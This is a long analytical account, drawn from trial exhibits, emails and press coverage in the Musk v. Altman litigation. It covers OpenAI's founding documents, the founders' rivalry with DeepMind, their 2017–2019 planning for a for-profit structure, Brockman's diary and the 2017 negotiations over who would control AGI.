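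The post also announced that the funders had committed $1 billion, though OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Altman had hoped in October to have Gates "locked down next week", but the post did not name him among the donors. Brockman and Altman had planned on $100 million until Musk told them on 22 November to use a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. He said that the commitment was real and that he would cover whatever others didn't. OpenAI wrote in March 2024 that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else.

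### Which articles of incorporation?

The founders' legal commitments are in the certificate of incorporation that OpenAI filed in Delaware on 8 December 2015 and also sent to California in 2017. Its specific purpose is "to provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to" AI. In it, OpenAI said that the public would benefit from the results and that the corporation would try to make its technology open source "when applicable". Accounts of the trial disagree about the certificate's wording. The Verge's summary of Exhibit 16 gives the corporation's purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", but the original certificate doesn't mention AGI.

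The AGI wording comes from an amendment of 23 April 2020, according to a footnote in *Not for Private Gain*, so the exhibit is probably a later restatement. Delaware restatements repeat the original filing date, which would explain the mix-up over the date. PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* quotes "charitable and/or educational purposes", which is in the 2015 text but not in the passage The Verge gives, so reporters may have read two different versions.

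Both versions bar the corporation from being organised "for the private gain of any person", so the central complaint against OpenAI doesn't depend on which one is right, but other arguments do. The open letter's signatories rely on the 2020 wording to argue that building AGI was never OpenAI's mission, only a means to it. But in June 2015 Altman described the mission as creating the first general AI. OpenAI (2025) also attributed the later language to its founders when it told California's attorney general that they had adopted the mission of making AGI benefit humanity. The launch post included a similar aim, to advance "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity, but the founders didn't write that into the certificate.

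Musk left the board two years before the amendment, so he served as a director under the 2015 statement of legal purpose. That wording helps his case in one respect, because it included the aim of open-sourcing the technology, which the 2020 text replaced with an aim to "distribute" it. But the words "when applicable" weaken the original promise, and the certificate doesn't define them.

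## Fear of Google DeepMind as a reason for speed

OpenAI filed a certificate promising to open-source technology "when applicable". Less than four weeks later, Sutskever told his co-founders roughly when he expected OpenAI to stop doing so. He was responding to a warning from Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, the competitor they feared most.

Fear of Google DeepMind underlies much of what the founders later wrote about money and speed. The argument, pieced together from their messages, is that a rival will gain control of AGI unless a counterweight exists, and that a counterweight is useless if it falls behind. In this argument, keeping up takes the best researchers and then billions of dollars, and publishing everything helps the rival. Nobody set out the whole argument at once. Several people added to it between 2015 and 2020, and some parts have much better support than others.

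### Larry Page and the fight for staff

Musk's fear of Google began with Larry Page, a co-founder of the company. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reported that Musk testified Page had called him a "specieist", meaning someone who puts humans ahead of digital beings. This is Musk's side of an argument with a former friend. According to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, Musk said in his September 2025 deposition that the friendship ended when OpenAI recruited Sutskever from Google. Musk said that Page, Hassabis and Google's other co-founder, Sergey Brin, "did everything they could" to keep Sutskever.

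Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* recounts that on launch day Altman told Musk he had "just got word" that DeepMind would make OpenAI's staff "massive counteroffers" to "try to kill it". Altman didn't name his source. Brockman wrote two months later that OpenAI had raised each founding employee's salary by $100,000 the day after the launch. So OpenAI was probably already spending more on salaries in its first week because of a rumour about DeepMind.

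### The January 2016 exchange on openness

*Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces an email about OpenAI that Hassabis sent Musk on 2 January 2016. Hassabis had seen Musk, Altman and their colleagues "extolling the virtues of open sourcing AI" in interviews. He denied that open sourcing would "magically solve the safety problem" and called it "actually very dangerous". He linked to *Should AI Be Open*, which criticised Altman's idea of many AIs keeping one another in check, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

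Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders within minutes, and Sutskever replied within the hour, offering no counter-argument. He explained that the danger described in the essay was a "hard takeoff", in which AI improves so fast that people have little time to correct mistakes. If that happened, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. As AI came closer, he wrote, it would "make sense to start being less open". The "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed, answering "Yup".

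Three weeks before this email, OpenAI had promised openness in a launch post that carried Sutskever's name. The post presented openness as part of OpenAI's purpose, while the only benefit Sutskever mentioned in the email was hiring. The post left out both that benefit and the safety exception. The exception soon became public. In March 2016, Brockman got Musk's approval for a statement to *Wired* magazine that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. That statement didn't mention recruitment either.

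Google's policy staff apparently took OpenAI's openness more seriously than OpenAI's founders did. In May 2016 Brockman told Musk that the staff wanted to talk and seemed to fear OpenAI would persuade the public that closed-source AI was wrong. According to The Verge, he planned to answer that "it's fine to make money off this stuff" and that OpenAI might one day have revenue of its own.

The exchange with Hassabis also weakens part of Musk's later case. In his first lawsuit, Musk complained that OpenAI had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, Fortune reported. But in 2016 he had agreed that OpenAI would eventually stop sharing its science. Sutskever's reason for stopping was that a dangerous person might copy the science, though, and Musk's "Yup" did not commit him to secrecy for a business partner's benefit.

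### From talent to billions

In a 2016 email, Musk told Brockman and Sutskever that a dinner with Hassabis before OpenAI's founding had been "extremely alarming", according to an account in The Verge reposted by Digitpatrox. He wrote that DeepMind was playing in the Super Bowl while OpenAI was playing in "the Puppy Bowl", a televised spoof with puppies. In February, when Brockman asked how much to offer new recruits, Musk told him to go higher or "we will get whipped by Deepmind". He said DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

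Two months later he wrote a calmer version for a New York Times journalist. He wrote that no one company or person should control AI's power, and added, "that is why we created OpenAI". He gave the same motive in public as in private, but didn't name the company he feared.

In a February 2016 email, Sutskever wrote that the field still lacked key ideas, that top people produced those ideas, and that massive computer clusters mattered less. In a June 2017 email, he attributed 95 percent of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly, and estimated that the smallest competitive cluster had become 10 to 100 times larger. OpenAI published both emails in December 2024. Under his new view, competing with Google would take far more money, because a nonprofit with an attractive cause might compete for researchers but couldn't easily match Google's spending on computers.

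In December 2016 Musk told associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was "moving very fast" and that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been "the wrong move". He complained that the "sense of urgency is not as high", so he was thinking about speed as well as money.

Andrej Karpathy, who was on OpenAI's founding team until Musk hired him for Tesla in June 2017, made the fullest argument about cost. On 31 January 2018 he sent Musk a count of papers submitted to a leading AI conference, with 83 from Google and 20 to 30 from each of the top universities. He sent the argument about cost late that night.

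DeepMind's operating expenses were about $250 million in 2016, excluding computing power, and Karpathy guessed they might now be half a billion a year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about $20 billion in 2016 and could easily afford it. OpenAI's tax return for 2016 lists about $13 million in revenue. Karpathy strongly suspected that computing power was necessary for AGI and "possibly even sufficient", because the core algorithms had changed little since the 1990s. Anyone could copy a published algorithm almost immediately, but few could run it at scale. A lab that published its research but couldn't seriously compete might therefore "be making things worse" by helping Google for free.

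Sutskever argued for secrecy because he worried that an unscrupulous stranger might copy dangerous work when AGI was close, while Karpathy worried that Google was already copying useful work. Karpathy's argument has a weakness, since OpenAI could also copy Google's published algorithms, and by his own count Google published far more. He also had an interest in the conclusion, because he worked for Tesla and recommended attaching OpenAI to the company as the "most promising option".

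### Musk's forecasts and what happened

Musk put numbers or near-certainties on the race several times.

| Date | Musk's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | DeepMind's chance of "creating a deep mind" probably passes 10% within two to three years, though maybe not 50% | DeepMind had not built AGI by early 2019, which a forecast in this range allows for |
| January 2018 | OpenAI is on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" without immediate and dramatic action | OpenAI created a capped-profit company and took Microsoft's money in 2019 |
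| 26 December 2018 | OpenAI's chance of being relevant is 0% "without a dramatic change in execution and resources" | The change in resources came in 2019, so nobody can test the forecast directly |
| A few days later | OpenAI "will only get further behind" | Wrong, since by 2023 Google was reorganising its AI work in response to ChatGPT |

The two gloomiest forecasts are conditional, and OpenAI met the condition. Musk's defenders can fairly say he identified the right problem, but he was wrong when he said on 1 February 2018 that Tesla was "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google". Karpathy, who could see no other route to Google-scale capital within a decade, was also wrong.

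The estimates are also a poor guide to what Musk thought the real odds were. He wrote in 2016 that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors" and repeated the advice to Altman in the last of these emails. Someone who overestimates competitors on principle will make alarming forecasts regardless of the evidence. The 0% email seems to have followed news about AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. PC Gamer found that Musk had linked to a newspaper article about it, adding that "they are doing a lot more than this". AlphaZero was an impressive research result, but success at chess was weak evidence that another lab would be irrelevant to AGI.

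Altman, who wanted to keep Musk's goodwill, asked to meet and discuss how to raise the percentage. Altman thought OpenAI had a good plan and a good path to the capital but wasn't executing fast enough. In October 2020, after Musk had publicly criticised OpenAI for giving Microsoft an exclusive licence to its language model GPT-3, Altman defended the deal in a text to him. He wrote that OpenAI could not "hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars", and that Microsoft seemed the way to get them "with the least compromise". Musk had used almost the same words about Google in 2018, so the text is better evidence of what Altman thought would persuade Musk than of why OpenAI chose Microsoft, though that argument may well have been OpenAI's reason too.

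Musk replied that OpenAI shouldn't be, or appear to be, hypocritical. "At least change the name," he wrote.

### "Slow Demis down"

On 16 February 2018, as Musk was leaving OpenAI's board, Zilis proposed slowing Demis Hassabis down rather than going faster. She texted Musk that a good future was very unlikely "if someone doesn't slow Demis down". She thought it "fundamentally irresponsible" not to find a way to do so, and told Musk he underestimated his ability to influence Hassabis "directly or otherwise slow him down". Musk suggested a phone call that night but doubted he could do it "in a meaningful way".

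The published texts don't specify a method, though PC Gamer compares Zilis to a mob boss. In a November 2017 email brainstorming about an AI lab at Tesla, she had advised Musk to "find a way to get Demis", according to a report on her testimony published by TechYes, a site that mirrors The Verge. She thought Hassabis wasn't immoral, "just amoral", and that time around Musk might make him think about humanity more. Three months later she may still have had recruitment or persuasion in mind, though "otherwise" could also mean something less friendly.

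In July 2018 Zilis also passed on a rumour, which she had heard from Altman and "another friend", that some people close to Hassabis avoided company email because they feared he was reading it. This is hearsay among rivals, at least two steps removed from anyone who could have known, so it is evidence only of how they talked about Hassabis, not that he spied on anyone.

### How good was the case against Hassabis?

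The founders had good reason to believe Google was ahead. Nadella agreed in his deposition that Google was by far the dominant player in machine learning around 2015. The claim that Hassabis would use this lead to rule is much weaker, although Sutskever and Brockman also accepted in 2017 that he could create an "AGI dictatorship". In the messages quoted here, no one cites anything Hassabis said or did that shows such an aim. In the one exchange where he speaks for himself, he warns a competitor about safety. That warning suited DeepMind's interests, but Sutskever largely accepted it.

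Hassabis also had a boss. Google ran DeepMind as a separate company within Alphabet until 2023, when Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged it with another Google AI team. Fortune's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026) reports that Hassabis gave up the top job in August 2026. He became Alphabet's chief scientist, and his successor reports to Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Altman's original worry, that Google would build powerful AI first, describes the ordinary risk better than Musk's picture of one man ruling the world. The head of a laboratory might still seize a powerful system before his employer could react.

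### Did OpenAI intensify the race it feared?

The obvious objection to the founders' argument is that a second serious competitor makes the first one hurry, and there is some evidence that this happened. Pichai merged Google's two AI teams after "the explosion of ChatGPT" and a renewed threat in search from Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, according to The Verge's introduction to a 2023 interview with Hassabis. Nobody can know how fast Google would have moved without these pressures.

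OpenAI's best reply is that Google was already spending heavily, so the choice was between a race and a monopoly. A monopolist might have moved more slowly, but outsiders would have had little power to correct it if it governed AGI badly. OpenAI could also limit the harm by refusing to race to the end. Brockman argued this to Musk on the day of the "certain failure" email. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote, and OpenAI was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". In his view, it was better to let Google win than to risk a catastrophe, an outlook he called "better red than dead", after the Cold War slogan for preferring communist rule to nuclear war.

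This is a serious answer, and it puts the two dangers in a sensible order. But Brockman presented it as part of keeping the "moral high ground", which he called OpenAI's "biggest tool", and as an outlook OpenAI needed to "communicate". In the same email he proposed growing from 100 people at the end of 2018 to 900 two years later. A promise to stop near the finish also wouldn't slow the years of acceleration before it, when a lab might have used the extra time to work on safety.

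The reply works only if the counterweight is better governed than Google, and by 2023 Musk no longer believed it was. In May he texted Altman that he worried Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI". He had already started xAI, a new competitor to OpenAI. That year Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, emailed Nadella that it was very important not to "lose researchers to Demis or Elon".

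## Private planning for a for-profit OpenAI, 2017 to 2019

Sutskever's change of mind about computers gave OpenAI's leaders their main argument for giving up the pure nonprofit. In December 2024 OpenAI wrote that it had realised in "early 2017" that it would need billions of dollars, but the emails it published as evidence date from June and July that year. On 12 June Sutskever asked for ten times as many GPUs, the chips that train AI models, within one or two months. Musk replied the next morning that they should find "the least expensive way" to stop computing power from being a constraint.

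### Sutskever's compute argument

Sutskever made the full case on 12 July, in an email headed "The business of building AGI". He argued that neural networks, one of the earliest ideas in AI, had always been right and had only lacked fast enough hardware. He said breakthroughs had come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of experiments that run longer. The speed of the available computers therefore limited what anyone could discover. He compared AI to physics, where cleverness can't make up for a particle accelerator that is too small.

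He admitted that the field still lacked several key ideas, but he expected researchers to find them once they could run the right experiments. He thought hardware would become ten times faster every year for four or five years. In as little as four years, he thought, researchers might run an experiment overnight with "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm, which would take another two to four years to find.

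He wanted OpenAI to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible. The hardware would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. Staff would grow from 55 to 200 by January 2020. Hardware spending would then have to rise exponentially, though he had "reason to believe" that reaching AGI would take less than $10 billion in total hardware spending.

The first year's hardware would cost $17–18 million, which a charity could hope to raise. It was about half of the roughly $33 million in revenue on OpenAI's 2017 tax return, which The Verge lists among the exhibits. The case for a company depended on the $10 billion, and Sutskever showed no calculation for it. He also expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years, which was too optimistic. But he was right that the cost would reach billions. Microsoft alone agreed to invest $13 billion between 2019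 and January 2023, going by the figures in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the January 2026 ruling that sent Musk's case to trial.

### From a conversation to a registered company

On 13 July, the day after that email, Brockman and Sutskever met Musk to propose a merger with Cerebras, a start-up that designs AI chips. Brockman texted Zilis that night that the conversation "turned into talking about structure". By his account, Musk said that a nonprofit had definitely been right early on but "may not be the right one now". Brockman and Sutskever agreed "for a number of reasons", which Brockman did not list. Musk was still seeking donations, and was about to ask someone for one at Sun Valley, an annual gathering of business leaders.

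Eight days later Musk sent the two men a news story about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He thought it might be "another reason to change course". Brockman replied that the path "must be" a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, then a for-profit company doing research and hardware from 2018, and finally a "government project (when: ??)". A long redaction follows this list, so any explanation he gave there is not public. If he meant the third stage seriously, the company would have been a temporary step toward government control. OpenAI's public launch post still described a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

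On 11 August an OpenAI program beat some of the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. "This is the triggering event," Musk wrote that evening, and he said it was time for OpenAI's next step. Later that month Zilis and Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, discussed the paperwork for a for-profit company. In September Musk texted Zilis and others that they should get going on "the OpenAI B Corp, as I promised Greg and Ilya".

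Birchall registered the company on 15 September on Musk's instructions, according to both OpenAI and Musk's own text. It was a public benefit corporation named Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. The Verge lists the filing under OpenAI, Inc., which is the nonprofit's name, but Musk's company was a separate entity and the nonprofit did not change its form. The founders never used the new company because their talks broke down over shares and board seats five days after it was registered.

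### The nonprofit assurances

Musk ended the talks by telling the others either to leave and start something or to "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay". Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Zilis relayed to Musk that Altman was "great with keeping non-profit" and that Brockman would "like to continue with the non-profit structure".

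In these messages Altman and Brockman stated a preference, but they did not promise never to form a company. Musk knew the difference, since he had asked for a commitment. According to The Verge, Zilis told him that Brockman and Sutskever would have to guarantee they wouldn't go off and do something else. Musk's October terms, which OpenAI says they never accepted, also included a promise not to quit for some time. They asked Zilis whether a for-profit with Musk was still possible, and she said he had told her it could be, but not for six to nine months.

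At least one funder had apparently heard about the summer's plans and disliked them. Zilis told Musk that, according to Altman, Holden Karnofsky, who then led the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was "irked by the move to for-profit" and might give more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. The account is third-hand, and Altman may have exaggerated the offer. If it is accurate, the founders knew that their choice of structure mattered to a funder.

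### Brockman's diary

The Wall Street Journal reported from the trial that Brockman has kept a journal since 2010, typing on his laptop as he works through decisions. Musk's lawyers obtained hundreds of pages of it and called it a diary, while OpenAI's lawyers called it a journal.

In September 2017, during the dispute with Musk, Brockman wrote, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon." He asked himself whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick, and then, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would destroy "our ability to choose (though maybe we could overrule him) and the economics". The passage is good evidence that Brockman wanted to be very rich and that money affected how he judged Musk's offer, but it doesn't show that money was his only reason, since he listed control first among the things he would lose.

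He partly disclosed this motive in the "Honest Thoughts" email, in which he and Sutskever admitted that they were hoping for a financial return. Musk therefore knew about the motive in general terms, but not about the billion dollars. The other donors and the public received no such email.

Brockman wrote part of the 6 November entry (Exhibit 161) before a meeting with Musk and part afterwards. In what seems to be the earlier part, he records Altman saying that if Brockman and Sutskever weren't going to be happy with the nonprofit, "let's figure out the b-corp". Sutskever had "some pref for b-corp" but "can be made happy in the non-profit world". After breakfast together, Brockman and Sutskever concluded that "we truly want the b-corp". Musk's lawyers quoted that line but not what follows, which says that the two also wanted to get back to work and that it was "not super clear how we get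 there".

Brockman then worked out what to tell Musk. He wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He drafted something he thought they could say, that they had concerns and wanted "to see the fundraising landscape". So he was warning himself against a promise that might turn out false. The Next Web changed the meaning by dropping the "if", and reported that he had described his public commitment to the nonprofit mission as "a lie". Even with the "if", the entry isn't harmless, because Brockman considered a switch within three months likely enough to plan his words around it.

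In a later, more damaging passage, Brockman wrote that he couldn't see OpenAI becoming a for-profit "without a very nasty fight". He predicted that Musk would "correctly" say they had not been honest about their continuing wish for a for-profit company, "just without him". Musk's lawyers cut those last three words in their filing. Musk already knew that the others had wanted a for-profit, but he might not have known that they still wanted one without him.

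After the meeting Brockman wrote down what Musk had told him. Musk hadn't expected to provide 70 percent of the cash, and he thought donors would "run to the hills" when they saw the $10 billion OpenAI would need, but he encouraged the team to try. Brockman then had "another realization", that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him", meaning "to convert to a b-corp without him". He wrote that this would be "pretty morally bankrupt". He was giving himself a reason not to do it, though readers can easily mistake the passage for a confession.

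Despite his resolve, he wrote days later, under the heading "our plan", that he liked the idea of "making the billions" and that "maybe we should flip to a for profit". *Musk vs. Altman*, Roytburg's (2026) preview of the trial for Fortune, joined the first remark to the "nasty fight" line as if the two had been written together. On their own, the two "our plan" remarks show that the for-profit was still under discussion shortly after he and Sutskever had told Musk they wanted to raise money in the nonprofit.

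### OpenAI's reply and the judge's ruling

OpenAI published longer extracts on 16 January 2026. It said Brockman and Sutskever feared that accepting Musk's October terms would trap them in a nonprofit that couldn't raise enough money, while he built a competitor at Tesla. They thought it would be deceptive to accept and then form a company without his approval, so they didn't accept. OpenAI also said their preference for a for-profit "was not a secret", because they had shared it with Musk and his staff.

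This explains the "three months later" sentence well, but the "correctly" sentence less well, because there Brockman was worried about hiding a wish, not breaking an agreement. OpenAI also left out the entries about $1 billion and "making the billions", although the judge had quoted both in her ruling the day before.

The longer extracts show that the 6 November entry ranks three options: a B-corp with a suitable control structure, then a well-funded nonprofit, then quitting to do "our own thing". So when Brockman told Musk that they wanted to raise money in the nonprofit, he was describing a plan he was willing to follow but not the one he preferred. By the tests set out earlier, not telling Musk about that preference was an omission, and the preference mattered to Musk.

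Gonzalez Rogers used the diary only to decide whether the case needed a trial. OpenAI had asked her to rule in its favour without one, and at that stage a judge must read the evidence in the light most favourable to the other side. She wrote that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive", as quoted in Finviz's *The Idea Of Elon Musk 'Under Oath' Excites Sam Altman*. She compared the private November note with the September email in which Zilis relayed Brockman's support for the nonprofit. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026), Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said the ruling confirmed "substantial evidence" of knowingly false assurances. But she had found only that a jury could reasonably disagree about Brockman's intent, and the jury never reached that question.

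When OpenAI's lawyer asked Brockman at the trial whom he had written the journal for, he replied, "Myself." He said that having it read in public was "very painful" but that there was "nothing in there that I'm ashamed of". He had stopped writing about OpenAI in the journal in 2023.

Brockman also testified that he, Altman and Sutskever had discussed removing Musk from the board. According to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, he and Sutskever decided against it because removing Musk felt wrong personally, even though it felt right for the mission. She connected this with the line about stealing the nonprofit. Brockman was a defendant explaining himself more than eight years later, so his testimony needs support from the time. The same entry provides some, as it records Sutskever's feeling that they "morally should not be kicking elon out".

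### The coin offering

In January 2018 the founders considered an initial coin offering, which raises money by selling digital tokens to the public. OpenAI says that in mid-January Musk agreed to raise $10 billion this way, with a for-profit subsidiary, and told them they had solved the long-term funding problem. OpenAI quotes no document showing that he agreed. On 31 January he wrote that he had considered the idea and would not support it, because it would cause "a massive loss of credibility".

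Brockman replied that night that his own thinking had moved the same way and that Altman was working on another fundraising structure. He also wrote that OpenAI should "try our best to remain a non-profit", because its duty "should be to humanity". This was a weaker promise than the one he had refused to make in November. Gonzalez Rogers later cited it as a continuing assurance to Musk. But Brockman also told Musk that the people they had approached had some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments". Investors expect a return, so a careful reader could have seen that OpenAI might move toward a for-profit structure.

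### What Microsoft and Musk heard in 2018

Musk left the board on 20 February, agreeing to "continue to donate and advise". OpenAI says he told the staff at a farewell meeting that they should pursue the path they saw to raising billions a year. The published documents show little else about what ordinary employees knew. The cap table from September 2017 listed proposed shares for employees by name, but they may not have seen it.

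In March, Altman shared plans with Microsoft for a "new commercial venture" selling hardware for training AI and related services. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, responded in an internal email, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open research effort so that its leaders could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". Scott was guessing about the donors, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate to colleagues.

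Musk was told more than the public. In April Zilis told him that most of the money in the first funding round would probably come from Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, perhaps with some from companies. In the Charter it published that month, OpenAI said it expected to need substantial resources, but it did not mention a for-profit company.

### "In the spirit of a donation"

On 31 August 2018, Altman sent Musk a term sheet summarizing the proposed conditions for investors in a new for-profit partnership called OpenAI LP. According to a warning in a purple box at the top, investors could lose everything and would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody could know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". The partnership would put its principles ahead of profit and might never make a profit. The nonprofit's directors would owe their duties only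 to the nonprofit.

Musk did not reply. Zilis forwarded the email to Birchall, who saw a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure". He wrote that he was a "super fan" of making money by doing great things, but he wasn't sure the structure fitted the "noble cause for humanity, not doing it to make money" narrative. He thought it would be hard to argue that the investors weren't very focused on their returns.

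Birchall was wrong about the document, because ordinary companies don't tell investors that they have no obligation to earn a profit. He was more accurate about the investors, since Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 in exchange for rights to as much as $20 billion in profits, a return no donor gets.

### Altman's equity

In the covering email, Altman told Musk that his "current thought" was to take no equity. He wrote that he wasn't doing it for the money and that he liked "being completely unconflicted and just focused on the best outcome for the world". But he said he might want equity if OpenAI seemed unlikely to build AGI but was "going to build something valuable".

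If OpenAI was going to build AGI, Altman might one day have to choose between the world's interests and investors' profits, and owning shares could bias him. If it was going to be an ordinary successful company, he saw less need to give up the money. The email therefore leaves room for him to change his mind later, but only if the mission had failed.

In October 2022, after Musk complained of a "bait and switch", Altman texted him, "I personally have no equity and never have", and reminded him that OpenAI had offered Musk shares when it set up the capped-profit company. This matches the 2018 email. However, OpenAI has acknowledged that Altman had a small indirect interest through a Y Combinator fund.

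Altman had first shown a draft of the text to Zilis, who by then sat on OpenAI's board. In the draft he defended the capped-profit structure partly on the grounds that it "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". The message he sent to Musk, as quoted by The Verge, is worded slightly differently and lacks that clause. If the quotation is complete, Altman removed the only safety reason he had given.

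### The March 2019 announcement

Altman sent Musk a draft of the public announcement on 6 March 2019, and OpenAI published the final version on 11 March. In the final version, OpenAI said that the partnership would help it raise capital "while still serving" its mission, that investors and employees would receive a capped return, and that the mission came before investors' returns. According to the draft, investors understood "that they should never expect a profit".

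According to deposition testimony on OpenAI's behalf, the partnership's private terms set a cap "north of $250 billion", and only profits beyond it would be shared with the nonprofit. OpenAI also moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property into the for-profit. Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman told Musk about the transfer or the specifics of the cap. The published post did give one figure, a limit of 100 times the investment for first-round investors. A warning to expect nothing is consistent with a cap that high, but someone who heard only the warning would have misjudged how much money was at stake.

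OpenAI and the judge describe Musk's response slightly differently. OpenAI says his only feedback on the advance copy was a request to "be explicit that I have no financial interest in the for-profit arm." In the judge's account, he ignored the advance copy and wrote this on 11 March, after seeing press coverage. Either way, he knew about the for-profit arm by that day.

### Necessity or false assurances?

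In the motion that Gonzalez Rogers rejected, OpenAI (2025) argued that by 2017 its mission clearly needed more capital than donations could supply, and that it decided in 2018 to create a for-profit subsidiary for this reason. Its tax filings support the claim about donations. It received about $133.2 million in charitable contributions from 2016 to 2020, while Brockman had estimated that it would need up to $150 million for 2018 alone. Musk also agreed at the time that a nonprofit might no longer be suitable, which makes it hard to argue that the others invented the problem to enrich themselves.

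But OpenAI could need capital without needing to give its founders shares or become a particular kind of company. In the same notes where he gave the $150 million estimate, Brockman wrote that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". OpenAI had time in late 2017 to test whether donors would give more, and Karnofsky may have been willing to give more. The September diary entry also shows that Brockman was considering his own wealth while he judged what the mission required.

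Musk claims that his co-founders reassured him while they kept planning a company. The diary supports this for a few weeks in November 2017. His claim is weaker after that, because they told him about investors' interest the following January and sent him the term sheet that August. Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law at Loyola University Chicago, told Roytburg that it was hard to see how Musk was defrauded unless someone had explicitly promised never to create a for-profit subsidiary. Brunson doubted that an email containing such a promise existed.

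The timing of the payments also weakens Musk's case. He gave OpenAI about $38 million, including just under $10 million in office rent after he left the board. Birchall held back the regular $5 million quarterly donation in August 2017, with Musk's approval, before Altman and Brockman gave their assurances, so those assurances can't have led to most of the payments. Musk also kept paying rent until September 2020, a year and a half after the public announcement.

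Other donors and the public have a better complaint than Musk, because he took part in the first for-profit plans, registered a company himself, and received the term sheet more than six months before the announcement. Nothing in the published record shows that smaller donors had the same warning.

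## The 2017 dispute over who would control AGI

By August 2017, Musk and his co-founders had agreed that OpenAI needed a company to raise money. They spent about six weeks negotiating its terms, and the hardest question was who would control the company if it built AGI.

### Zilis's memo

At the time, Zilis was the go-between for Musk and OpenAI. On the last weekend of August, Brockman asked to talk with her, and Sutskever joined them. Just after midnight on Monday 28 August, she emailed Musk a list of seven open questions with Brockman's and Sutskever's comments.

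Brockman and Sutskever asked whether Musk insisted on absolute control, or whether the others could overrule him in an extreme case where "literally everyone else disagreed". They also asked how many hours he would work. The more hours he worked, the more control they would accept, but they feared that a part-time leader with full control would make decisions without knowing enough.

In the memo, as quoted by The Verge, Zilis thought that "*the* non-negotiable" for them was an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI.

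This left Musk plenty of room to run the company. Zilis thought the two would accept "near full control" by him if he worked five to ten hours a week, provided that he had to share power after the first two or three years, whatever happened to the other founders. The time limit fits Sutskever's July forecast that AGI was at least four years away, since on that schedule Musk would have had to share power before AGI was built.

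Musk answered seven minutes later. "This is very annoying," he wrote. "Please encourage them to go start a company. I've had enough." He didn't say which part of the memo annoyed him, and it also included requests for more equity. But he knew from that night that his co-founders objected to one person controlling AGI.

### The shares

The talks continued anyway. According to OpenAI, Zilis texted Brockman on 4 September that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about holding between 50 and 60 percent of the shares. DW reported that Altman told the jury in 2026 that Musk had first suggested 90 percent, and that the figure "softened, but it always was a majority". The 90 percent figure doesn't appear in the 2017 messages on OpenAI's page.

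Later in September Birchall sent Musk a cap table that gave Musk 51.20 percent and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01 percent each, with the remaining 15.77 percent apparently for employees. Birchall described it as the version "that Ilya and Greg are proposing". So Sutskever and Brockman, who would soon warn Musk about a dictatorship, had proposed giving him a majority, though he had probably made it a condition.

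They had also increased the equity they wanted. In August, Zilis thought they would accept stakes slightly larger than a tenth of Musk's, but 11.01 percent was more than a fifth of his 51.20 percent. When Brockman emailed Musk a proposed cap table, with notes on how much each founder could invest, Musk replied, "Guys, you are pushing too hard here."

Shareholders usually elect a company's directors, so someone with 51.20 percent of the votes can usually choose the whole board. The founders planned to assign board seats to particular people instead, which would have limited Musk more. But the 4 September texts show that Brockman and Zilis didn't know when, or whether, the company would "transition to traditional board". If it had done so while Musk still held a majority, he could probably have picked every director.

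### The board seats

Sutskever offered Musk three seats on a board where Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would have one each. Early on 13 September, Musk asked for four seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He wanted the board to grow to 12 people, or probably 16 "if this board really ends up deciding the fate of the world".

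The table shows what Musk and his appointees could have done without anyone else's vote, assuming they voted together and ordinary decisions required a majority of the directors.

| Board | Musk's seats | Votes needed | Musk's power in an ordinary vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever's offer | 3 of 6 | 4 | Can block a decision but can't make one alone |
| Musk's opening board | 4 of 7 | 4 | Can decide alone |
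| Opening board plus one director | 4 of 8 | 5 | Can block a decision but can't make one alone |
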